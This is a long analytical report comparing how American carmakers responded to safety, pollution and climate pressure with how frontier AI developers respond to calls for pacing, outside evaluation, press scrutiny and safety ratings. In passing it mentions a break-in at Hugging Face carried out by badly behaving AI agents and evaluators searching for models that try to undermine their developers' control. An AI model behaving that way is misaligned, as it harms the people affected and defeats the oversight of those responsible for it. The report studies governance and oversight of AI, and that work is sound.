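Nader (1958), in *The American Automobile Designed for Death?*, put the annual toll of car crashes at about 40,000 deaths and at least 110,000 permanent disabilities. After two decades of safety campaigns, the number of deaths was about the same as in 1937, although Americans were driving far more and deaths per mile had therefore fallen.

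Politicians were slow to take up the issue. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, held hearings in 1956 that the press hardly noticed. A modest bill for safety features on federally purchased cars took from 1959 to 1964 to become law. The pace picked up in 1965, when Senator Abraham Ribicoff held hearings with help from Nader, who published *Unsafe at Any Speed* at the end of that year. Reviewers covered the book widely, and Albaum suggests this was partly because the hearings had alerted the press to the subject. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, thirty years after the Roosevelt conference asked for voluntary change.

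The law created an agency that could set compulsory safety standards, and the first ones it issued included seat belts. Henry Ford II warned that if his company could not meet the standards, "we'll have to close down", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. Ford stayed open, and the law made belts and headrests standard in every new car, after decades of appeals had achieved them only as options.

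But the law did not make carmakers want to build safer cars. Few people wore seat belts, so the agency turned to devices that protect people automatically, especially airbags. Ford and GM had helped develop airbags, yet they opposed rules that would in practice have required them, and the dispute lasted two decades. The agency also grew weaker. Mashaw and Harfst found in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that, after defeats in court and the Reagan administration's deregulation, the agency had largely stopped making new rules by the mid-1980s and concentrated on recalling defective cars. Geels and Penna use the case to explore the cyclical path, on which an issue can move backwards when public attention or political will declines.

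Safety became a selling point for cars in the late 1980s. A 1984 federal rule required carmakers to phase in automatic protection but let them choose between airbags and automatic belts. Buyers preferred airbags because they believed them to be safer. In 1990 Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, called them "the most important safety advancement since four-wheel brakes", according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*. Geels and Penna date the industry's comprehensive change in technology, beliefs and mission to this period.

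Albaum concludes that regulation and markets are not simple opposites. He had been an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag requirements, and a research institute that campaigned for them supported his book, so he is not neutral. But the order of events favours his conclusion, because American buyers could choose airbags in large numbers only after a rule had pushed carmakers to offer some kind of automatic protection. Airbags then spread to Canada, Australia and much of Europe, where customers asked for them because of the American experience.

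### Air pollution and climate change

American exhaust rules in the 1970s were meant to force carmakers to invent new equipment, but did not specify what it should be, according to Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research organisation. The companies complied grudgingly, but the work eventually led to computer-controlled engines. By 1983 they had also introduced the three-way catalytic converter, which removes three kinds of pollutant from exhaust.

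The rules changed the cars much more than they changed carmakers' priorities. Penna and Geels found that carmakers remained generally unconcerned about the environment. The companies were more interested in minivans and sports utility vehicles, which earned high profits and counted as light trucks, a category with looser fuel standards. In an earlier study, Penna and Geels classed air pollution as a halted path because pressure weakened and the industry resisted harder before the issue had run its course.

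For climate change, the researchers followed the same companies from 1979 to 2012. They counted newspaper headlines, entries in congressional records and car patents to see when pressure and innovation rose or fell, then looked for causes in the history of each period. Public attention grew after Senate hearings in 1988 and reached a record in 2007.

The industry first responded jointly. In 1989 GM, Ford and Chrysler helped form the Global Climate Coalition, which attacked the science of global warming. GM also worked on an electric car, mainly to show that it could still innovate, and exhibited a prototype in 1990. Unexpectedly, California's air regulator took the prototype as a sign that electric cars were ready, and required them to make up 2% of the biggest makers' sales in 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. The makers lobbied hard against the targets, and the regulator dropped the early ones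 in 1996. GM had planned to build 25,000 electric cars a year by 2000, but by 1997 it had leased only about 760.

Voluntary programmes also helped the American carmakers avoid regulation. In 1993 they joined a government partnership to develop efficient cars and obtained a freeze on fuel economy rules in return. An industry journal later wrote that the partnership had produced "few tangible results". But Toyota and Honda had taken it seriously and developed hybrid cars in response. The success of Toyota's Prius then forced the American companies to bring out their own hybrids.

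By 2000 all three American companies had left the Global Climate Coalition, partly because they feared that denying climate change would damage their reputations. They accepted that it was a problem but continued to oppose tougher fuel standards. In Europe, carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008–2009. When it became clear that they would miss the target, policymakers moved to compulsory limits.

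The financial crisis of 2008 drew attention away from the climate, but it gave the American government unusual power over GM and Chrysler, which needed public money to survive. In its first rescue plan, GM promised about $2.1 billion for hybrids and a car that could run mainly on electricity. A government task force doubted that these would make enough money, and GM set aside nothing for them in its second plan. By 2012 the carmakers had returned to profit and were again lobbying against California's electric-car requirements. Hybrids and electric cars made up only about 3.5% of American car sales in 2013.

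Penna and Geels concluded that the issue had stalled at "phase 3½". Carmakers kept patenting cleaner technologies even when public attention fell, so the earlier pressure may have had some lasting effect. But the carmakers did not commit to selling these technologies on a large scale. Penna and Geels blamed weak and poorly aligned pressure, and the lack of agreement on which technology should replace the petrol engine.

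### How much the car cases can establish

In all three cases, companies changed deeply only after new expectations had shaped regulation or consumer demand. Regulation changed what carmakers built, and demand, where it appeared, also changed how they understood their business. Before that, public pressure led to cheap improvements, such as door latches, and ended some public denial. It also helped produce the laws, so its indirect effects were much larger than its direct ones.

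A company that cared only about profit would behave the same way. Bad publicity usually costs it less than redesigning its main product, but adding a precaution pays off when a law makes leaving it out expensive or when customers demand it. Geels and Penna similarly think an industry is unlikely to change its core beliefs unless solving the problem also makes economic sense.

It also matters who benefits from the precaution. An airbag protects the car's buyer and their family, while a cleaner exhaust mostly protects strangers. Of the three campaigns, only the safety campaign ended in full reorientation.

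The evidence has serious limits. *The co-evolution of societal issues, technologies and industry regimes* (Penna, 2014), the thesis that brings the three cases together, covers only one industry in one country. For the climate study, Penna and Geels chose the United States partly because they expected conflict between companies and government to be especially sharp there. Industries with less at stake, or with a more cooperative relationship with government, may change earlier.

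All three cases were also prominent enough to attract historians, so they exclude problems that faded in the first phase and problems that companies solved quietly before a movement formed. We therefore cannot use them to estimate how often social pressure succeeds. They also do not test whether a norm can pass a tipping point, the share of adopters beyond which it spreads without further pushing.

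Part of the finding is also true by definition, because the model's final phase includes both consumer demand and reorientation. A researcher who knows how a story ended can usually find a phase to match each period. California's electric-car requirement belonged to phase 4 but came in phase 2, and Penna and Geels explained the mismatch by pointing out that the state had passed it to reduce local air pollution. That is true, but with enough such explanations the model could fit almost any history. A stronger test would specify the signs of each phase in advance and look for them in many industries.

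Google left Project Maven without being forced to by law or a loss of customers, but it gave up only one contract and kept its main business. Its departure is therefore not a counterexample to the car cases, which concern changes to the product a company depends on. A developer that stopped training more capable models would be making that kind of change.

### Where frontier AI stands

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies Geels's ideas to AI. Herrera treats AI as an emerging regime in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes new capabilities possible, and those capabilities may or may not raise productivity. In his view, governance can come too late if companies and public services have already organised their work around AI and cannot easily replace it. Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon illustrates how quickly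 money can tie a young industry to its present course. Herrera's propositions are conceptual, and he does not test them.

At the end of 2026, frontier AI fits best between phases 3 and 4 of the five, roughly where Penna and Geels placed carmakers on climate change at the end of their study. Placing AI there is also an interpretation, not an established result.

**Phase 1, neglect.** Frontier AI has mostly left this phase. Politicians hold hearings on it, and the press covers it constantly. But outsiders know little about models that companies use only internally, so some problems with those models may still be neglected.

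Some of the AI industry's conduct fits **phase 2, defence**. Investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. But AI developers have no common front of denial like the Global Climate Coalition. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, before it passed.

The AI industry most closely matches **phase 3, voluntary promises and hedging**. Developers publish their own safety frameworks and pay for safety research while continuing to build more capable models. Anthropic's warning that it would lose to rivals if it slowed down alone resembles the carmakers' complaints about cost. The lack of a comprehensive federal law also fits this phase, but the binding rules in California and the European Union do not.

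**Phase 4, substantive policy.** SB 53 turned a voluntary promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty. OpenAI's offer to work with states on rules and the pauses of 2026 also point towards this phase. But the laws so far mostly require developers to assess risks, take precautions and report what they did. A developer can usually comply without changing its plans for more capable models, much as carmakers could meet the fuel standards with better petrol engines.

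**Phase 5, a market for safety.** OpenAI's marketing of GPT-6 Astra is an early sign that a market for safety is forming. A model that stays within the limits its user sets protects the buyer, as an airbag does. Preventing a stranger from using a model to build a weapon mostly protects other people, as cleaning exhaust fumes does, and the car cases give little reason to expect buyers to demand that kind of safety.

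AI has moved through the early phases much faster than the car issues did. Car safety took thirty years to go from the Roosevelt conference to a federal law, while California passed SB 53 less than three years after ChatGPT's release. But the technology is also changing much faster. A car design stayed in production for years, whereas OpenAI replaced its shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks. If a campaign took even ten years to win a law, that law could describe systems that nobody used anymore.

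Frontier AI has few developers, but American carmaking was also concentrated, with three dominant companies. Toyota and Honda, as outsiders, helped to break the American makers' united position by selling hybrids that those companies had dismissed. Anthropic entered the AI industry as a comparable outsider, with caution as part of its appeal. But it now has a large stake in the race for capability, and newer competitors can attract customers with low prices or open weights instead of safety.

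The AI companies also talk about danger differently from the carmakers, who long denied that the design of their cars contributed to deaths. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so campaigners do not have to spend decades getting the leading companies to admit the problem. But a company can easily admit a problem and still resist regulation, as Ford and GM did when they went on fighting fuel standards after accepting climate change. Penna and Geels therefore advise policymakers not to treat companies' statements of commitment as evidence that no further policy is needed.

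AI also lacks an agreed solution. Doctors could ask for stronger door latches and seat belts because they knew what was injuring people. Proposals for frontier AI include slower development, outside evaluators, tighter containment and new training methods, but nobody knows which combination would keep much more capable systems under control. In the climate case, similar uncertainty gave carmakers a reason to keep hedging.

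A serious accident could push the AI industry past several phases at once, especially if investigators could trace it to one developer's model. Pressure could also fall, as it did after 2008, if a recession made jobs and investment seem more urgent. Anthropic has already withdrawn its pledge to pause, so the industry can also move backward through the phases.

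## How a norm spreads, and when it stalls

The carmakers changed once laws or buyers made it worthwhile. Frontier developers might change sooner if they copied one another's precautions. Political scientists and sociologists have studied how such copying starts and what stops it.

### Three stages

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm among governments into three stages.

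In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to accept a new rule of conduct. Henry Dunant, for example, campaigned for the protection of wounded soldiers and helped to found the Red Cross. In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm mainly because others have and they want to be in good standing with them. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit, as with women's right to vote, which hardly any government still debates.

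Early adopters usually believe in the norm, while many later ones care more about their reputation. A late adopter therefore has more reason to do the minimum that others will accept.

Finnemore and Sikkink placed the tipping point between promotion and cascade, and suggested that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and by the end of the year more than 120 had signed the treaty. Some adopters also matter more than others. Support from Britain and France, which made landmines, counted for more than support from a country that had no landmines. The United States, Russia and China, which held some of the largest stockpiles, never joined.

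A third of five AI developers is fewer than two companies, so the figure is little help here. The point about important adopters applies much better, because each of the five builds the product the norm is about.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why a cascade can fail even when most people are nearly ready to join it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

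His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot unprompted. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter. The riot ends with one participant, although the two crowds are almost identical.

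In general, let *N*(*k*) be the number of people with a threshold of *k* or lower. The cascade stops at the first *k* for which *N*(*k*) = *k*, because *k* people are then acting and nobody else is willing to join. It stops at 100 people in the first crowd and at 1 in the second.

An observer of the second crowd might conclude that 99 people opposed rioting, even though 98 of them had the same thresholds as before. Similarly, if only one AI company adopts a precaution, the others may oppose it, or they may each be waiting for one more company to adopt it.

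### An experiment with names

Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a committed minority can overturn an established convention in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They divided 194 people among ten online groups. In each round the members met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both earned a little money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Nobody could see the whole group, but after enough rounds everyone in it was using the same name.

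The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners typed. Each group had 20 to 30 members, including the confederates, who made up 15% to 35% of it. Minorities below about 25% failed to change the convention, while those that reached about 25% won over most or all of the others.

This is good evidence that a tipping point can exist, but a naming game differs greatly from a corporate decision. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost nothing by switching once enough of their partners had switched. They also did best by matching everyone else. A developer may do best by doing the opposite, since a company that keeps going at full speed while its rivals slow down can take their customers. And the confederates lost nothing by holding out, whereas a company that holds out for caution is at a disadvantage for as long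 as it does so.

### The dispute over tipping points

Some climate change researchers hope that similar social tipping points will rapidly change whole societies, often citing past changes in norms such as smoking bans, the abolition of slavery and seat belt use. Geels and Ayoub (2023), in *A socio-technical transition perspective on positive tipping points in climate change mitigation*, reply that there is little evidence for such tipping points in low-carbon transitions, and that much of the writing on them is speculative. They repeat the criticisms that models of contagion suit the spread of information better than changes in norms, and that the experiments use volunteers in laboratories.

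The seat belt is a doubtful example anyway, since it took a federal law to make belts standard in American cars.

Tipping points have been clearer in technology. When more people buy a new technology, manufacturers learn to make it more cheaply, and the lower price attracts more buyers. According to the International Energy Agency, battery packs for electric cars became 86% cheaper between 2013 and 2024, and electric cars went from under 5% of world car sales in 2020 to 22% in 2024. Growing sales also give companies a reason to invest and to lobby for supportive policy, which lowers the price further.

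Beliefs still matter in Geels and Ayoub's account. In British offshore wind, large-scale building came before most companies and other groups committed to the technology, while with electric cars the commitment came first. Policymakers were crucial in both cases. The cases suggest that a new norm lasts longer when following it also becomes cheaper, though two successful technologies cannot rule out social tipping elsewhere.

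Outside evaluation of AI could become easier as more companies adopt it, because the second company to admit evaluators can copy the first one's contracts and security rules. Slowing development doesn't get easier through such copying, but each company loses less by slowing down when its rivals do too.

### Five companies

A company's threshold can therefore come from its costs. In the earlier worked example, two more months of testing cost the company $50 million plus $550 million in profit lost to the delay, and brought it $540 million in benefits. Suppose the loss from the delay falls by a quarter for each of the four rivals that also delays. If one rival delays, the total cost drops to $462.5 million, which is less than the benefit, so the company has a threshold of 1.

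Another company might believe that testing lowers the chance of the accident by only 0.2 percentage points. Its benefits are then $240 million, and it will join once three rivals have. A company that thinks testing does not improve safety gains only the $40 million of goodwill, which is less than the $50 million cost of the testing itself, so it will not join even if all four rivals do.

The table applies Granovetter's reasoning to five companies with different thresholds.

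| Thresholds of the five companies | Companies that adopt the norm |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, never | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, never | 3 |

If one of the five companies will never join, the norm can reach at most four. That refusal also holds back any company that has promised to act only if everyone does, as in the last row. A company never has to keep such a promise if a single rival refuses, even though the promise sounds cooperative.

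A lone holdout matters more for some harms than for others. Suppose each of five companies has a 2% chance of a disastrous accident in a year, and a precaution lowers it to 0.5%. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6% if no company takes the precaution, 3.9% if four do, and 2.5% if all five do. Getting four companies to take it is well worthwhile, although the holdout then accounts for about half of the remaining risk.

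Other harms depend almost entirely on the least careful company. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Much misuse of AI works the same way. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try all five companies' models and use the one with the weakest safeguards, so four careful companies may prevent very little.

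A single holdout can also lead the other companies to abandon the norm. The example assumed that each rival that hasn't adopted the norm costs a careful company the same amount. But if customers all switch to the fastest developer, one holdout could bring back the whole $550 million loss, and the other four would have reason to speed up again. Companies that compete year after year can sometimes deter this, but a simple threshold model leaves out repeated competition.

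### Pacing AI development

Anthropic's chief executive tried to start such a norm on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers.

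He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

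Anthropic committed to the first step, which involved evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. Starting there made sense because a promise to go slower means little if nobody outside the company can check it.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to have evaluators with the same kind of access. Elon Musk also backed the call, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker norm, since some of the dangers Amodei described arise inside companies before they release anything. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the supporters.

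Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the exception among the heads of the five companies. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

President Trump rejected the slowdown outright. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to Alberto. Trump does not run a developer, but the second step partly depends on his government, because the law can make it difficult for rivals to agree on limits. In China, the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, which did not bode well for the third step. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

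The leaders of four of the five companies had now endorsed pacing, the same number as in the third row of the table. But the model describes companies that act, and endorsing an idea requires almost no sacrifice. Approval of pacing, the injunctive norm, had spread faster than the practice.

Altman's quick promise suggests that OpenAI has a threshold of 1. But he also said pacing had been a main subject of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both companies had just had security incidents, and employees of frontier developers had written an open letter on pacing. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, or both companies may have been responding to the same pressures.

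A practice can spread through competition for staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care.

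### What the companies had done by December

| Promise or proposal | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: employee-like access for outside evaluators | Begun in October |
| OpenAI: the same access | Pilot projects with four organisations, on narrower terms |
| Agreed limits on pace among developers | Still a proposal |
| Anthropic: a later start for its next model | Under way, by the company's own account |
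| Anthropic: a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Announced as an experiment |

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the evaluation group that also reviewed OpenAI. METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The company had begun to keep its promise within five weeks, but how well it does so will depend on what the evaluators can examine and publish.

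METR's best-known report on Anthropic that autumn came from an earlier arrangement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the work was separate from the embedded evaluators. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of that period came before Amodei's essay, so the finding does not mean Anthropic broke a promise, but the company had roughly doubled its own pace while most of the industry debate it joined was about slowing down. McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

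OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

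That is serious access, but most employees have more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Before OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

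Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which six companies signed later in September, and did not mention Altman's commitment. Judging by the published terms, he is right, and OpenAI has kept the commitment only in part.

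A threshold model counts a company as either having adopted a norm or not, so it misses how the norm can weaken as it spreads. "Employee-like access" at one company became scoped access at the next, and a third company could use the same name for something weaker still. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. As a safeguard, Apollo's agreement lets it publish the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can compare what companies offer. Google, xAI and Meta do not appear to have announced evaluators with similar access.

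On 30 November, Anthropic went beyond evaluators and said it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and to improve its alignment. Pretraining will now begin in January 2027, or later if the security work is not good enough by then. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). Smaller research projects continue.

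*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can tell when training begins. It also points out that the company's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. But it also means that Anthropic made the decision before the November essay, and perhaps for reasons unrelated to setting an example. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models for sale in September and November as usual.

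Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's new waiting period suggests how much its caution depends on what its rivals do. Acting alone, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long.

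## News coverage, safety ratings and campaign groups

The other kinds of soft pressure depend on publicity, because rivals have to hear of a precaution before they can copy it, and customers won't leave over a risk that a company has kept secret. In the earlier worked example, outsiders had to threaten a larger loss when they were less likely to notice skipped tests. Reporters, raters and campaigners can raise both the chance that outsiders notice and the loss a company suffers when they do.

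Publicity alone sometimes changes a company's conduct. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples. Google adjusted its AI search answers in 2024 after one suggested adding glue to pizza sauce and the story spread from social media to the newspapers. Apple apologised and made its review of Siri recordings opt-in after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to private conversations. OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after Vox exposed them. These problems were easy for the public to understand and fairly cheap to fix, and none of the fixes delayed a new model.

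### From disclosure to cost

Publicity hurts a company only after four steps, any of which can fail. Someone must disclose or leak what the company did, an outsider must judge that conduct, an audience must care about the judgement, and that audience must be able to take something away from the company.

AI companies control most of the information about their safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades these companies, leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

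Outsiders who get information may still be unable to judge it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* warned that testing achieves little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe to release, or if the company does not have to listen to them. Signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but an auditor has some reason to be lenient with a company that pays it.

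Even a sound safety rating may fail to find an audience. Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch, a website that scored leading developers on what they were doing to make AI safer. He wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that the project was meant to win attention and was not on track to do so. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, as he explained in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, but as of July 2026 he had not updated it since September 2025.

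The audience may also have nothing to withhold from a developer. A boycott like the one against ChatGPT depends on people who use the product, and many of a developer's strongest critics don't. Campaigners planned a protest at Anthropic for the day of its stock market listing, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*, but investors bought the shares anyway.

### A model of the press as regulator

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask whether the press alone could make developers choose safety. Players in the model gradually copy whoever is doing better, rather than working out the best strategy in advance.

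Each round, one developer meets one user. The developer offers either a safe product, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one. The user can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow the advice of a news source. A careful source investigates developers and is usually right, but its readers pay for the investigation. A careless source is free but guesses, so it is right half the time.

The table shows each side's payoffs in one of the simulations, multiplied by 100. A user gains 40 from a safe product and loses 80 from an unsafe one. The developer gains 40 whenever a user adopts its product and loses 10 if it makes the product safe. The careful source is right 90% of the time, but consulting it lowers the reader's payoff by 5.

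| User's strategy | User, if product is safe | User, if unsafe | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 40 | −80 | 30 | 40 |
| Adopt nothing | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Follow the careful source | 31 | −13 | 26 | 4 |
| Follow the careless source | 20 | −40 | 10 | 20 |

Only readers of the careful source make safety worthwhile for a developer. With every other kind of user, the unsafe developer earns 10 more. Safety therefore pays when

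***g* × (2*a* − 1) × *B* > *K***

where *g* is the share of users who follow the careful source, *a* is its accuracy, *B* is what the developer earns from an adoption, and *K* is the extra cost of safety. With the values in the table, about 31% of users have to follow the careful source. If its accuracy fell to 60%, safety would not pay even if everyone followed it, because the left side could never exceed 8 and safety costs 10.

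Paying for careful news is the best choice for users only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better to avoid AI altogether, and above it they save money by adopting everything without checking.

Careful reporting can undermine its own success. In the simulations, it made developers safer, so users stopped paying for it, and unsafe developers did well again until users returned to the news. Safety also collapsed when it cost developers more than about 25 on the scale used, or when careful news cost readers more than about 35.

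The outcome also depends on the starting mix of strategies. The researchers tried more than a million starting mixes, and in 38.6% of them every developer ended up unsafe and no user adopted anything. In simulations where players occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the population could escape this outcome.

The model covers only harm to the user, as the researchers acknowledge. It might describe a health chatbot that gives its user bad advice, but not an AI system that helps someone else plan a cyberattack. Even well-informed users might keep buying a product that harms other people. The researchers also assume that the careful source makes random, unbiased mistakes and that each user follows only one source.

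Two other simplifications make the press look stronger than it is. Each reader in the model pays for their own accurate advice, but in practice an investigation costs about the same whether ten people read it or ten million, and most people can learn the result without paying. The simulations had 50 developers, so users had many alternatives to an unsafe one. With five frontier developers, a user who rejects all the careless ones may have few options left.

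### The AI Safety Index

A rating makes it easier to be informed, since a grade takes a few seconds to read while the documents behind it can run to hundreds of pages. The best-known rating of AI companies is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute published the fourth edition in July 2026.

The institute's staff gather the evidence, and seven outside experts set the grades. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Most of the evidence comes from public sources, such as company reports on new models, research papers, news stories and safety benchmark results. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,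 Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment: whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders test them.
- Current harms: safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks: the quality of companies' published policies on dangerous capabilities.
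- Existential safety: plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models and incidents, and conduct towards proposed laws.

Each expert grades companies in the domains they know about and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages those grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get an overall score, on a scale where A is 4.0 and F is 0.

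| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Current harms | Frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
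| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

OpenAI's score falls almost exactly on a boundary, and the institute prints its grade as C in the scorecard and C+ in the text.

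Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It had published a more detailed safety framework and was paying outsiders to find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and criticised it over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of real people, including minors. For the first time since the Index began, xAI also did not answer the survey. The French company Mistral came last. It had no published safety framework, did poorly on safety benchmarks and often played down the risks of frontier AI.

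Changes to the Index may explain some of the movement in grades. The new edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. A company's grade could therefore fall without any change in its conduct.

### Whether the grades changed anything

No company appears to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of its grade. This is only weak evidence that grades have no effect, because companies rarely credit their critics.

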